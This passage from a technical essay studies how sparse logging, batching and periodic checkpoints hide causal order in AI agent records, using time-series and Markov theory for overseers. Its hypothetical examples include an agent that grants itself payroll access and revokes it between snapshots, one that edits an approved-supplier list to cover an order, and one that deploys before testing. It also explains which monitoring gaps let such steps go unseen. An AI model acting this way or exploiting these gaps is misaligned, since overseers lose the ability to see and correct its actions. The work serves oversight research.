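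Exact cancellation is a coincidence, so Hyttinen and colleagues can reasonably assume it doesn't happen in a theory about unlimited data. Real records are limited, so near-cancellation matters too. If the −0.8 were −0.7, the apparent influence at k = 2 would be 0.05, a tenth of the true value. As a rough rule, detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes at least a hundred times as many entries. But cancellation requires paths with opposite effects, which would be plausible in an agent that overreacts and then corrects itself, and less so in one that simply accumulates evidence. In a real agent, k also varies, which makes it harder for an influence to stay hidden throughout the record.

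Gong and colleagues have a second example that leaves less to find:

```
A  = [ 0.6   0.6 ]        A² = [ 0.72   0    ]
     [ 0.6  -0.6 ]             [ 0      0.72 ]
```

Here the two series influence each other strongly. At k = 2 the delayed influences vanish in both directions, and this time the noise terms are also uncorrelated. If the noise is Gaussian, the record has exactly the same statistics as two unrelated series, so no analysis of it could reveal the connection.

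### Why same-moment effects do not repair the analysis

Analysts who find a link within a single moment have a standard remedy, which is to extend the model so that variables can influence each other at once:

```
x_t = B x_t + A x_{t-1} + e_t
```

The table B contains the influences within a moment. In the note-and-message example, using B to account for what happened between two entries gives a wrong answer whichever direction the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumes that the note acts on the message, then in the resulting model, raising the note's score by one unit immediately lowers the message's score by 0.24. If the analyst assumes the reverse, raising the message's score by one unit immediately lowers the note's score by 0.21. In the true model, raising the note's score by one unit raises the message's score by 0.5 one step later, and the message never affects the note.

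With Gaussian noise, both versions fit the record perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence for either of them. With any other noise, Theorem 3 of Gong and colleagues says that the extended model can't be right at all. The reason is a matter of counting. For two series, the model explains everything unpredictable in an entry as a mixture of two independent sources of noise. At k = 2 the example has these unpredictable parts:

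```
message:  e1(t) + 0.8 e1(t-1) + 0.5 e2(t-1)
note:     e2(t) - 0.8 e2(t-1)
```

Here e1 is the message's own noise and e2 is the note's. The two e1 terms affect only the message, so they can count as one source. The current e2 affects only the note, but the earlier e2 affects both the message and the note, in the proportion 0.5 to −0.8, so it needs a separate source. The terms therefore require three sources, but the model allows only two.

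An agent's scores are unlikely to be Gaussian, since most steps leave them unchanged and a few change them a lot. This at least makes the misfit detectable in principle, and Gong and colleagues use the same property to recover A from the record.

The theorem is worded a little too broadly. It covers every case in which one series influences another, but the proof works only if some variable has at least two effects, counting an effect on itself. The chain X → Y → Z without self-influence is an exception, because each variable has at most one effect, so a disturbance at an unrecorded step cannot affect two variables at once. Cook, Danks and Plis (2017) prove a closely related result with the right condition in *Learning Dynamic Structure from Undersampled Data*. They show that an ordinary vector autoregression with independent noise can describe the subsampled record if no variable has two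 effects, and almost never otherwise. The chain at k = 2 therefore gives a well-fitting model whose only arrow is X → Z, so a good fit does not show that steps were recorded often enough.

It is safer to read a same-moment link as a sign that something is missing from the record, which may be a step between the entries or, as Granger noted, a variable that nobody recorded. According to Danks and Plis, once a two-headed arrow appears at some k, it remains at every larger k, but recording more often might remove it.

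### When effects seem to come before causes

The path rules produce an arrow from Z to X only if Z influences X, directly or indirectly. In the linear model, a one-way influence stays one-way or disappears. Both results rely on the assumption that each step depends only on the previous one.

Suppose an agent rereads its last two notes before writing a new one and bases each message on the latest note. Its messages never affect its notes. An overseer records only the even-numbered steps. The message at step 10 reflects the note from step 9, which is missing from the record. That note also influences the note at step 11, and through it the note at step 12. The message at step 10 therefore helps predict the note at step 12, even given all the earlier recorded notes, and a Granger test would wrongly indicate that messages influence notes.

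Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2017), in *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling*, construct a mathematical example with two stationary series, meaning series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. One series influences the other, with no influence in return, but keeping only every second observation creates an apparent influence in the reverse direction. This contradicts an earlier claim that a missing influence stays missing after subsampling. It also qualifies a common view in econometrics. *Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality* reports that a number of studies found that subsampling preserves the direction of causality in stationary series. For non-stationary series, the same paper finds false two-way influences in systems of two variables.

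This error can arise with language-model agents because earlier steps stay in the prompt. Treating the whole prompt as the agent's current state helps only if the record includes the prompt. Otherwise, an arrow's direction in a subsampled record is weaker evidence than the path rules imply.

### What simulations add

Real records are short, so an overseer will also make ordinary statistical errors. Cook, Danks and Plis measured these on simulated data. They generated 1,000 random vector autoregressions, each with 20 variables and a fifth of the possible influences present. They simulated 4,000 steps of each, kept every step, every second, every third or every fourth, and fitted a new model to the first 1,000 entries that remained. The fit got worse with each increase in k, even though the number of entries was the same.

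They then adapted four standard methods to report two-headed arrows and tested them on random graphs of up to 30 variables. The main comparison used k = 2 and gave each method 1,000 entries from each of 100 graphs. All four methods reported few false arrows but missed many real ones. They missed more as the graphs grew larger and denser and as k increased. For graphs with 30 variables and a fifth of the possible arrows, the well-known PC algorithm typically reported no arrows. An adapted Granger test missed the fewest.

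Cook and colleagues attribute the missed arrows to path length. Each arrow in the measured graph stands for k consecutive steps of influence, and the two ends of a path are generally more weakly associated than neighbours are. Influences that accumulate are an exception in the table above, because they can look stronger at first.

Cook and colleagues counted false arrows by comparing each result with the measured graph that the path rules predict, not with the true graph. A method that reported X → Z for the purchasing agent at k = 2 would have been scored as correct, even though the true graph has no such arrow. The simulations therefore show how well the methods find the measured graph, but the low rate of false arrows doesn't include errors that come from differences between that graph and the true one.

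Two-headed arrows would warn the overseer about missing steps, but they are harder to detect than one-way arrows. When Hyttinen and colleagues simulated systems of six variables with k = 2 and only 200 entries, they detected one-way arrows more accurately. In their work on signal processing, Butler and colleagues found that recent methods of causal discovery are still sensitive to the sampling rate, as classical methods are.

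Agent logs are also harder to analyze because they mostly contain categories, such as which tool the agent called, rather than measurements. Cook and colleagues tested two methods on simulated categorical data, with graphs of 10 variables. The methods reported almost no false arrows, but they missed more real ones than the methods for continuous data did and tended to return nearly empty graphs. An overseer who runs such a method on a subsampled log and finds hardly any connections therefore learns very little about whether the agent's actions depend on one another.

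## What batching several actions into one entry does

Batching drops no steps, unlike subsampling. If an overseer averages the purchasing agent's scores over each block of k steps, every page, note and message counts towards an entry, but the order of steps within each entry is lost.

### The equation for a batched record

Suppose the scores follow the vector autoregression x_t = A x_{t-1} + e_t, and each entry is the average of k consecutive steps. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, work out the equation that links one entry to the next. For k = 2, where entry t covers steps 2t−1 and 2t, it is

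```
x̃_t = A² x̃_{t-1} + ½ [ e_{2t} + (I + A) e_{2t-1} + A e_{2t-2} ]
```

Here x̃_t is the averaged entry and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The terms have these meanings:

- A² x̃_{t-1} is the influence of the previous entry, carried forward two steps. A record of every second step has the same matrix.
- e_{2t} is the noise at the last step of the batch, which has had no time to affect anything else in the entry.
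- (I + A) e_{2t-1} is the noise at the first step. It counts once directly and once through its effect on the second step.
- A e_{2t-2} comes from the last step of the previous batch, which affects the first step of this one.

For general k, the matrix is A^k and the bracket contains noise from 2k − 1 steps, k − 1 of them from the previous batch. Statisticians call this model an autoregression with moving-average noise.

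Regressing each entry on the one before gives A^k for a subsampled record but not for a batched one, because consecutive batched entries share some of the same noise. With the note-and-message numbers used earlier (0.8, 0.5, 0 and −0.8), the note's influence on the message is exactly 0 in A², but regressing each two-step average on the one before gives about 0.45, even with unlimited data. A Granger test would therefore detect the influence in the batched record but miss it in a record of every second step.

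The estimate of 0.45 is close to the true 0.5 only by luck. If the note carries over at +0.8 instead of −0.8, the same regression gives 0.84. It also estimates a slight influence of messages on notes, about −0.03, when there is none.

An analyst can still get A^k by using the entry two places back, which is unrelated to the current entry's noise because noise overlaps only between neighbouring batches. Going from A^k to A is harder. Gong and colleagues prove that unlimited data determine A if the analyst knows k, the noise is non-Gaussian and differs in distribution between series, there are no hidden common causes, and some technical conditions hold.

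The overseer must know whether the record is batched or subsampled, because a method designed for one can fail completely on the other. In simulations with two series, k = 2 and 300 entries, the new method estimated A with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. The group's earlier method, for subsampled data, had an error of 0.085 on the same kind of batched record. The true values in A lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so guessing zero for all would have given an error of about 0.083.

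### When the batches are very large

Averaging the original equation over a whole batch gives the average of steps 2 to k+1 on the left and the average of steps 1 to k on the right. These differ only in their first and last steps, and the difference shrinks to nothing as k grows. In the limit, both sides contain the same average:

```
x̃ = A x̃ + noise
```

The delay has vanished, and the old step-to-step influences now act within a single entry. For the purchasing agent, writing m for the average message score and n for the average note score, this becomes

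```
message:  m =  0.8 m + 0.5 n + noise    so   m = 2.5 n + noise
note:     n = -0.8 n + noise            so   n = noise
```

The message does not appear in the note's equation, so batching preserves the direction of influence but not its size. An effect of 0.5 per step appears as a same-moment effect of 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, which is five times too large.

The 2.5 correctly measures the effect of a sustained change in the note's score. If the score stayed one unit higher for the whole batch, each message would rise by 0.5 because of the latest note, by 0.4 because of what carried over from the previous message, by 0.32 from the one before that, and so on, for a total of 2.5. This figure would help an overseer decide whether to block all notes for an hour, but not judge how much one note mattered.

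The overseer also cannot correct the figure from the record alone. An apparent effect of 2.5 could be a per-step effect of 0.5 with a carry-over of 0.8, 0.25 with a carry-over of 0.9, or 2.5 with no carry-over. If the message tended to swing back, with a carry-over of −0.8, a true per-step effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.28. Gong and colleagues warn readers to interpret such magnitudes carefully.

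The slope can also be far from its limit. The next table shows the slope from regressing message averages on note averages in this example, for an unlimited record.

| k | Apparent same-moment effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 2.26 |
| Limit | 2.50 |

The estimate crosses the true value somewhere between k = 4 and k = 10, but there is no way to tell where from the record. Convergence is slow here because successive notes lean in opposite directions and mostly cancel when averaged, so the steps at the edges of the batch account for a large share of what remains.

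Convergence can be much faster. Gong and colleagues simulated two series that influence each other by 0.1 and 0.6 per step, which should appear as 0.5 and 2 in the limit. They estimated 0.51 and 2.03 at k = 10, but 0.52 and −13.5 at k = 2. They suggest using the large-batch method when k is above about 6, but that threshold seems too low for some systems, judging by the table.

In daily averages of temperature and ozone, where temperature is the known cause, the large-batch method found equal effects of 0.65 in both directions. The method for small k found an influence of about 0.1 from temperature to ozone and about 0.02 the other way, whether the assumed k was 1, 2 or 3.

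### When the agent responds in jumps

All of this assumes that influences are linear, but an agent's often are not. Suppose the agent holds an order whenever a page shows a price rise above 20 percent. If two pages each show a rise of 15 percent, it holds no orders. If one page shows a rise of 30 percent and the other shows none, it holds one. The average rise is 15 percent in both cases, so the batched record shows the same cause with different effects.

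*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024) examines what an analyst can still learn from batches large enough that the delays between cause and effect no longer show in the data. It defines two ways in which batched data can remain faithful to the true causes.

*Functional consistency* concerns methods that infer the direction of an influence from the form of the equation relating cause and effect. Such a method might assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise, and that no such equation holds in reverse. The data are functionally consistent if the batch totals also satisfy such an equation, and only in the correct direction.

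Nonlinear influences usually fail this test. In the price example, the average rise does not fully determine the number of holds, so the remaining variation has to count as noise. That noise is not independent of the cause, because the amount of variation depends on the average rise. If prices never fall and two pages average a 5 percent rise, there can be no holds, whereas at 15 percent there may be none or one. The function linking the totals can also change when the pages become more varied, even though the agent follows the same rule at every step. Someone comparing two batched records of the same agent could then infer a change in behaviour that never happened.

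Batching preserves the form of a linear influence but makes its direction harder to find. Methods for finding direction in linear data rely on non-Gaussian noise, but sums of many independent terms approach a Gaussian distribution. Fan and colleagues tested this with 10,000 entries from a simple linear system in which X drives Y. Their method found the right direction nearly every time for small k, but its accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, as k rose from 3 to 30. So finding the direction may need a small k, even though the large-batch equation needs a large one. For a nonlinear system, a corresponding method lost accuracy even faster.

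*Conditional independence consistency* is a weaker requirement. Many methods rule out a direct arrow from page to message because the page adds no information about the message once the analyst knows the note. The batched data are consistent in this sense if the page total also adds no information about the message total once the analyst knows the note total.

In general it does not hold, because the total of the notes does not reveal each note. Fan and colleagues prove that one linear influence can be enough to restore it. For instance, it holds if each message is a multiple of the current note plus noise. They then simulated batches of two steps and tested for a leftover link between X and Z, using a test that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time:

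| Influences | Chain X → Y → Z | Common cause X ← Y → Z |
|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 6% | 5% |
| Only X–Y linear | 5% | 5% |
| Only Y–Z linear | 9% | 5% |
| Neither linear | 18% | 58% |

The last column would apply to an agent whose notes determine both what it reads next and what it sends. With nonlinear influences, an overseer would find a false link between the reading and the messages more than half the time. The error rate may be higher for real agents, because the simulated variables had no memory from one step to the next. The proofs also require that the variable in the linear relationship not depend on its own past, but an agent's notes do because they persist.

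Batching can also make it harder to recover a whole causal graph. With 500 unbatched entries from a nonlinear system of four variables, three standard methods each recovered the graph about 90 percent of the time. Merging just two steps into one entry reduced the accuracy of all three, the best to about 70 percent. When one noise source had a higher variance, that method's accuracy was 13 percent with batching and 98 percent without it. In the linear version of the system, batching did not reduce accuracy.

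If X and Z both affect Y but not each other, their batched totals remain independent until the analyst takes Y into account, whether or not the influences are linear. In a further simulation, Fan and colleagues gave a standard algorithm the pairs of variables that were linked, and it found the correct directions in batched data. An overseer may already know some of the possible links from how the developer built the agent.

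### Cause and effect under one timestamp

Most agent logs contain events rather than scores, and they usually batch events by rounding their times. A log with times to the minute groups events into one-minute *time bins*, so the price-list reading, the note and the message all appear at 14:02.

The standard model for events that trigger other events is the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Each kind of event has a base rate, and every event temporarily raises the rates of the kinds it influences. When the data are binned, the usual versions count only events in earlier bins as possible causes. They would miss the purchasing agent's influences almost entirely, since its notes follow its pages within seconds. Some theory connects binned counts to the underlying causes. For example, *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025)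 proves the connection, but only as the bins shrink towards zero.

Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Hawkes Processes for Learning Causal Structure from Discrete-Time Event Sequences*, let events in the same bin be causes as well:

```
rate of v in bin b = base rate of v
                   + sum of φ_uv(b - i) × (number of u events in bin i)
```

The sum covers all event types u and all bins i up to and including b. The function φ_uv describes how strongly an event of type u raises the rate of type v after a given delay, and φ_uv(0) is the influence within the same bin. The model sets φ_vv(0) to zero so that a count is not used to explain itself. A search program then adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time, looking for the graph without loops that best balances fit against the number of arrows.

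Because the order inside a bin isn't recorded, the direction of causation has to be inferred from the counts. If pages arrive independently, the number per bin follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If each page also triggers a Poisson number of notes, the notes arrive in clumps and their variance is larger than their mean. With an average of one page per bin, two notes per page and 0.5 unrelated notes per bin, the number of notes has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 6.5. Notes can't be the cause in this kind of model, because the cause would have to be Poisson. Qiao and colleagues prove that the direction is always recoverable under these assumptions, given unlimited data and no hidden common causes. In their simulations, the evidence for the direction weakened as the cause's influence on the effect weakened.

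The result depends on one cause being able to trigger several effects. *Causal Discovery from Poisson Branching Structural Causal Model Using High-Order Cumulant* (Qiao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where each cause triggers at most one. Suppose there are 10 pages per bin on average, each page leads to a note half the time, and the agent writes another 5 notes per bin on average for other reasons. This gives exactly the same statistics as an average of 10 notes per bin, each leading to a page half the time, with another 5 pages on average from other causes, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

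The second case is probably closer to the purchasing agent, which writes at most one note per page. The 2024 paper shows that the order of page and message becomes recoverable if the page affects the message both directly and through the note. Both effects are plausible in agents that keep the whole page in the prompt. Cüppers, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery from Event Sequences by Local Cause-Effect Attribution*, offer another model, in which individual events trigger individual effects after varying delays. They prove that the model can recover both instant and delayed effects under its assumptions.

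An agent that acts too regularly may break the assumptions of all the count models. If it completes a round every fifteen seconds, each minute contains four pages, four notes and four messages, and counts that never vary carry no information about causal direction.

### How accurate the methods are on binned logs

The best evidence comes from telephone networks, whose devices log alarms that set off other alarms. Qiao, Cai and colleagues used eight months of alarms from 55 devices, with 18 alarm types, and checked their results against causal links supplied by experts. When they widened the time bins from one second to nine, the accuracy of rival methods fell, but that of their own method, the structural Hawkes process, rose. They attribute the rise to wider bins hiding timestamp errors caused by communication delays. In their simulations, where the timestamps were exact, wider bins made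 their method less accurate too, although it remained the most accurate of those tested.

Agent logs can have the same fault, for instance when several machines with slightly different clocks write to one log. Fine timestamps that put actions in the wrong order may then be worse than coarse ones that leave the order unknown.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Prior-Driven Multi-Scale Causal Discovery in Topological Event Sequences for Anomaly Tracing*. They score each method by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported, and has a maximum of 1. On simulated alarms of 20 types, their own method's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.33 as the bins widened, and the number of changes needed to correct its graph rose from 3 to 25. The drop in accuracy is unsurprising because the method counts only strictly earlier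 events as causes. They did not test the structural Hawkes process, so the results do not show how much a same-bin term would have helped.

On three real alarm logs, the method's F1 was 0.56, 0.41 and 0.40, the best of the eight methods on each. On the two logs with lower scores, it found about 91 percent of the real arrows, but only about 26 percent of the arrows it reported were real. An overseer with such a graph would have most of the real arrows but little way to tell them from the false ones. These methods also receive a map of the network, which rules out influences between distant devices, and an agent's log may not come with one.

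Events in one bin may also act jointly, as when an agent sends a message only if it has both a note and an approval. *Resilient Concurrent Causal Discovery for Topological Event Sequences* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining each event with the two before it. Its program learns by predicting the next event in the sequence, so the log must still list events in a meaningful order.

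### Parallel calls, scripts and hourly summaries

Agent records batch actions in several ways, and they differ in how much of the order they preserve.

| Record | Order within an entry | Order between entries |
|---|---|---|
| One message with parallel tool calls | Lost, unless each call has its own start and end time | Kept |
| One script with many effects | Lost from the log line, but partly visible in the script | Kept, unless the script leaves something running |
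| A summary of each hour | Lost, apart from hints in the wording | Kept, if the summary assigns actions to the right hour |

Grouping parallel tool calls into one entry obscures causes the least, because no call's result can have prompted another call in the group. The missing order matters mainly when one call edits a file that another reads. Start and end times show the order if one call finished before the other began. If the calls overlapped, the overseer may need a causal model in which events have duration. Cornanguer, Cüppers and Vreeken propose one in *Causal Discovery from Interval-Based Event Sequences*, where an event can influence others while it is still happening, as a patient's symptoms influence treatment. They also try to identify which particular occurrence caused each effect, which an overseer would want to know for overlapping calls.

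A script is more serious because its actions can depend on each other. One script could read the price list, write the note and send the message, which would put the whole causal chain in one log line. If the log keeps the script's text, the overseer can see the order the commands should have run in. But the text does not show which branch the script took or how many times a loop repeated, and commands that run in the background can finish in any order.

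An hourly summary loses the most. At five seconds per step, it covers 720 steps. In the linear example, a carry-over of 0.8 per step becomes negligible long before the hour ends, so successive hours would look unrelated and every influence would appear within a single entry. The writer of a prose summary also selects what to include instead of averaging, perhaps ordering it by importance rather than time, and none of the theorems above covers those choices. If the summary gives totals, such as 240 pages, 240 notes and 235 messages, the count models apply in principle. But with at most one note per page, the totals for pages and notes would fit either direction of influence equally well.

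## What periodic checkpoints hide

Unlike an hourly summary, which describes some of the agent's actions, an hourly checkpoint records only the state of the files and settings. The overseer has to infer the actions by comparing one checkpoint with the next.

### Net change

The difference between two checkpoints is the *net change*, the combined result of every step in between. Steps that cancel out don't appear in it. Suppose the purchasing agent gives itself access to the payroll folder at 14:10, reads a salary file and removes the access at 14:12. The snapshots at 14:00 and 15:00 are identical, although the agent now has the salaries in its prompt. A snapshot at a random moment in that hour would have a one in thirty chance of showing this access.

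Undoing a step does not undo its effects. If the agent adds a supplier to the approved list, places an order and then restores the list, the next snapshot contains an order with a supplier that isn't on the list. The overseer might conclude that the ordering system ignores the list, when the system did enforce it and the agent had briefly changed it.

Snapshots don't record the sequence of the changes that survive. If the agent leaves the supplier on the list, the snapshot looks the same whether the approval came before the order or was added afterwards to cover it up. Ten changes between two snapshots could have happened in more than three million different sequences. File modification times narrow this down, but they usually give only the time of the last write to each file, and a program can alter them.

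Many tests of agents lose this information by design. τ-Bench, for example, counts a task as solved if the run ends in a state equivalent to a target state, so many different sequences of actions can be correct (*A Matter of TASTE*, 2026). That is reasonable for grading, but it does not show which step produced the result. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), some newer benchmarks take snapshots during the run to award partial credit. *DENSE* (2026) labels each action by what it contributed, including actions that later ones undid. To do this, it gives the judging model the complete sequence of actions and observations.

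Checkpoints have one advantage over logs because the agent's own account does not bias them. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compares judges that read the record of an agent's actions with judges that inspect the state it left behind. The two kinds failed on different episodes, so using both caught more harm. The record's framing also swayed the judges that read it. The paper advises against giving one judge both sources, because a judge given an account of events stops inspecting the state.

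### A cycle that seems to run backwards

Suppose a coding agent edits a program, tests it, deploys it to customers, and then starts the next edit. Each stage takes one step, and every snapshot includes a status field with the current stage.

| Snapshot taken | Stages in the record | Apparent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | edit, test, deploy, edit | Correct |
| Every 2 steps | edit, deploy, test, edit | Reverse order |
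| Every 3 steps | edit, edit, edit, edit | No change |
| Every 4 steps | edit, test, deploy, edit | Right order, a quarter of the speed |

If the company requires a test before each deployment, an overseer who sees a snapshot every two steps would wrongly accuse this agent of breaking the rule every time. An agent that repeatedly edits, deploys and then tests would seem to comply, because keeping every second step changes the recorded order to edit, test, deploy.

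With a snapshot every three steps, the agent seems idle while it releases one version after another. With a snapshot every four steps, events appear in the right order, but the overseer counts only one in four deployments. The same arithmetic explains why the causal arrows reversed at k = 2 in the loop of messages, replies and pages.

### Aliasing

The cycle is like a wheel that makes a third of a turn at each step. Two steps turn it two-thirds of a turn forward, which leaves it in the same position as a third of a turn backward. Engineers call it *aliasing* when a fast motion produces the same samples as a slower one. Aliasing is why wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

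The standard protection is the Nyquist–Shannon rule, which requires more than two samples per cycle of the fastest motion. With exactly two, a wheel makes half a turn between samples and looks the same whichever direction it turns. The agent's cycle takes three steps, so the interval between samples must be shorter than 1.5 steps, which in practice means the overseer must record every step.

An overseer can't tell from the snapshots whether they satisfy the rule, because a fast cycle sampled too rarely looks just like a slow cycle sampled often enough. Butler and colleagues, writing about signal processing, point out that the rule also assumes a limit on how fast the signal can change. They leave open whether an equivalent rule exists for causes. If the agent opens a permission once, for a single step, there is no cycle to sample. A regular schedule is certain to catch it only if the gaps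 between snapshots are no longer than the time the permission stays open.

Aliasing also affects systems that combine a cycle with random movement. In *Measuring the Arrow of Time*, Bhandari (2026) constructs two such systems. One makes about an eighth of a turn between snapshots, and the other makes one full turn and about an eighth. Their probabilities of moving from one recorded state to the next agree to 14 decimal places, so no amount of snapshot data could distinguish them.

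Direction can fade from the record even without aliasing. Bhandari measures it by how much the relationship between successive snapshots changes when the record is reversed. In one example, the measure peaks at 0.150 when the system's half-life (the time for half the effect of a disturbance to disappear) is about 0.7 of the interval between snapshots. When the system runs sixteen times faster, the measure drops to 0.0003 because each snapshot is almost independent of the last. Bhandari suggests estimating the half-life from the data and checking that it is comparable to the interval. This helps detect fading but cannot detect aliasing, since the two systems above have the same half-life.

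### Working back from random moves

Few agents follow a fixed cycle. A *Markov chain* is a more flexible model, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The one-step probabilities form a matrix P, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and every row adds up to 1. The k-step probabilities are P^k. An overseer with a snapshot every k steps can estimate M = P^k, and has to take a k-th root of M to find P. A valid root has no negative entries, and its rows add up to 1. M may have no valid root, or it may have several.

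For example, if M shows every state unchanged after three steps, it has three valid roots. The agent may never move, or it may cycle through the states in either direction. Linear models allow more possibilities because influences can be negative. Gong and colleagues note that the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which represents no change, has infinitely many square roots.

A permission that is either off or on gives a less extreme example. Suppose the snapshots are two steps apart. If the permission is off in one snapshot, it is on in the next with probability 0.3, and if it is on, it is off in the next with probability 0.4. Two different processes fit exactly, apart from rounding:

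| Process | Chance per step of turning on when off | Chance per step of turning off when on |
|---|---|---|
| Permission seldom changes | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Permission usually changes | 0.66 | 0.88 |

In the second process, a permission that is off has a 0.30 probability of being on two steps later. It can turn on and stay on (0.66 × 0.12), or stay off and then turn on (0.34 × 0.66). The agent changes the permission in about 22 percent of steps in the first process and 76 percent in the second, yet the snapshots have the same statistics.

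### The embedding problem

Mathematicians have mostly studied this question for processes that can change at any moment, at constant rates. The rates form a matrix Q, and snapshots one time unit apart give M = e^Q, the matrix exponential of Q. The *embedding problem*, which Gustav Elfving posed in 1937, is to determine whether a given M could come from any valid Q. Solving it means taking a logarithm of M instead of a root.

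David Kendall solved the problem for two states. A valid Q exists exactly when the two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to more than 1, and then it is unique. *Recombination in discrete and continuous time from the viewpoint of Markov embedding* (2026) gives the formula, where a and b are the probabilities of switching and I is the identity matrix:

```
Q = -log(1 - a - b) / (a + b) × (M - I)
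```

Suppose the permission's snapshots are an hour apart, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 as before. The probabilities of staying put are 0.7 and 0.6, so a solution exists. In that solution, the permission turns on at a rate of 0.52 per hour while off, and turns off at 0.69 per hour while on. The agent then grants the permission about 7.1 times a day on average, but the snapshots show only 4.1 changes from off to on. The overseer can therefore estimate how many grants went unseen, though not when they happened. This estimate assumes constant rates, which rules out the process in which the permission usually changes at each step, even though an agent that acts in steps could follow that process.

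Larger systems are harder to check. In 1962 John Kingman proved that a constant-rate process fits M exactly when M has a positive determinant and a valid n-th root for every whole number n. Singer and Spilerman, in *The Representation of Social Processes by Markov Models*, a 1976 paper for sociologists, observe that nobody can check infinitely many roots, and offer simpler tests that can rule a process out. Kingman and Williams describe one of these tests. If the snapshots show moves from A to B and from B to C but never from A to C, no constant-rate process fits, because such a process always has some chance of making both moves within one interval. This rules out a constant-rate process for the edit, test and deploy cycle when the snapshots are four steps apart.

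In a short record, though, a move may be missing only because it is rare. Israel, Rosenthal and Wei (2001), in *Finding Generators for Markov Chains via Empirical Transition Matrices*, examined three tables of yearly changes in bond ratings, and all three failed the test. In one table, some bonds fell from AAA to AA and others from AA to B, but none fell from AAA to B within a year. They suggest that more years of data might have filled such gaps, and they use constant-rate processes that fit only approximately.

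For an agent that acts in steps, the overseer needs to know whether M has a valid k-th root. *The complexity of divisibility* (2016) proves that questions of this kind are NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of states grows.

### Several processes behind one record

Israel and colleagues give a small case in which two constant-rate processes produce exactly the same M. With the coding agent's stages as labels, the rates per snapshot interval are:

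```
One-way cycle
          edit    test    deploy
edit      -2π      2π       0
test       0      -2π       2π
deploy     4π      0       -4π

Two-way moves
          edit    test    deploy
edit     -2.4π    1.6π     0.8π
test      1.6π   -2.4π     0.8π
deploy    1.6π    1.6π    -3.2π
```

Each row lists the rates of moving from that stage to the others, and the negative number makes the row add up to zero. In the one-way cycle, the agent tests every edit before deploying it. With two-way moves, a third of the moves out of editing go straight to deployment. A one-way cycle in the opposite direction produces the same M if the rates are 2π from edit to deploy, 4π from deploy to test and 2π from test to edit. So an overseer could know M exactly and still not know whether the agent ever skips a test.

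The example is exact, but it is extreme because one snapshot is almost no help in predicting the next. Every row of M is approximately 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, and the rows differ only in the sixth decimal place. Singer and Spilerman give a similar four-state example, in which the two processes cycle in opposite directions. They explain that the rows have to be this similar only when there are few states. With more states, the ambiguity can arise even when successive snapshots are clearly related, and an agent's work usually has many possible states.

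Sampling error can also point to the wrong process. Singer and Spilerman show two four-state transition matrices whose entries differ by at most 0.006. Each fits exactly one constant-rate process, but the two processes lead to conflicting conclusions about how the system moves between states. Estimating a probability of about a quarter with a standard error of 0.006 takes roughly 5,000 observations per starting state, so four states would need about 20,000 hourly snapshots, which would take more than two years to collect.

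More frequent snapshots help because at most one constant-rate process fits if every state is more likely than not to be the same in the next snapshot. At longer intervals more than one may fit, and once several do, their number generally grows with the interval. For agents that act in steps, meeting this condition does not guarantee a single answer. The permission met it, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, but two one-step processes still fit. The overseer could choose between them only with other information, for example that the permission usually lasts longer than one step.

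*Efficient Bayesian Inference for Discretely Observed Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2025) treats this ambiguity as a more fundamental problem than computing time. It restricts the processes under consideration so that only one can fit. Whether the answer is correct then depends partly on whether the restriction is true.

### Irregular and random snapshots

Uneven gaps between snapshots can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the overseer also has some snapshots of the permission taken three steps apart. If the permission seldom changes, the chance that it goes from off to on over three steps is 0.36. If it usually changes, the chance is 0.50. The overseer can distinguish these two cases with a modest number of snapshots.

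In general, an overseer who knows P² and P³ can calculate P directly, provided P² has an inverse:

```
P = P³ × (P²)⁻¹
```

The same approach works for any two gaps with no common divisor greater than 1. For the edit, test and deploy cycle, snapshots two steps apart show the reverse order and snapshots three steps apart show no change, but combining the two gives the correct order. Gaps of two and four steps would not help, because both are even.

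In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that the ratio of the two gaps is irrational. *The Continuous Latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework* (2026) proves this for a class of processes that drift back towards an average, and Israel and colleagues state it for Markov chains. Petrica and Popescu (2024), in *Generic local identifiability for ODE inverse problems from discrete observations*, prove a related result for linear systems without randomness. When regular snapshots narrow the possibilities to separate candidates, one exact snapshot off that schedule identifies the right one. The paper also shows that taking all the snapshots very close together can greatly amplify measurement errors.

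Taking snapshots at random times varies the gaps between them without any planning. *Discrete-time Markov chains with random observation times* (Aurouet and Patilea, 2025) presents a method for this situation, motivated by banknotes, which banks see only occasionally. The method groups pairs of observations by the number of time units between them, estimates a transition matrix for each gap, takes the corresponding root and averages the results. If an estimate has no valid root, the method adjusts it to a nearby matrix that has one.

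With a gap of two steps, this method would give the process in which the permission seldom changes, because it always uses the principal root, which here is the one without rapid switching. An overseer who suspects aliasing should therefore compare the roots from different gaps before averaging them. If the roots differ by more than chance would explain, the principal root may be wrong, or P may have changed during the run.

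The method also requires that the timing of a snapshot give no extra information about the state the agent had reached. A system that saves a snapshot whenever the tests pass violates this condition, because every snapshot then shows a working program, however often the agent broke it in between.

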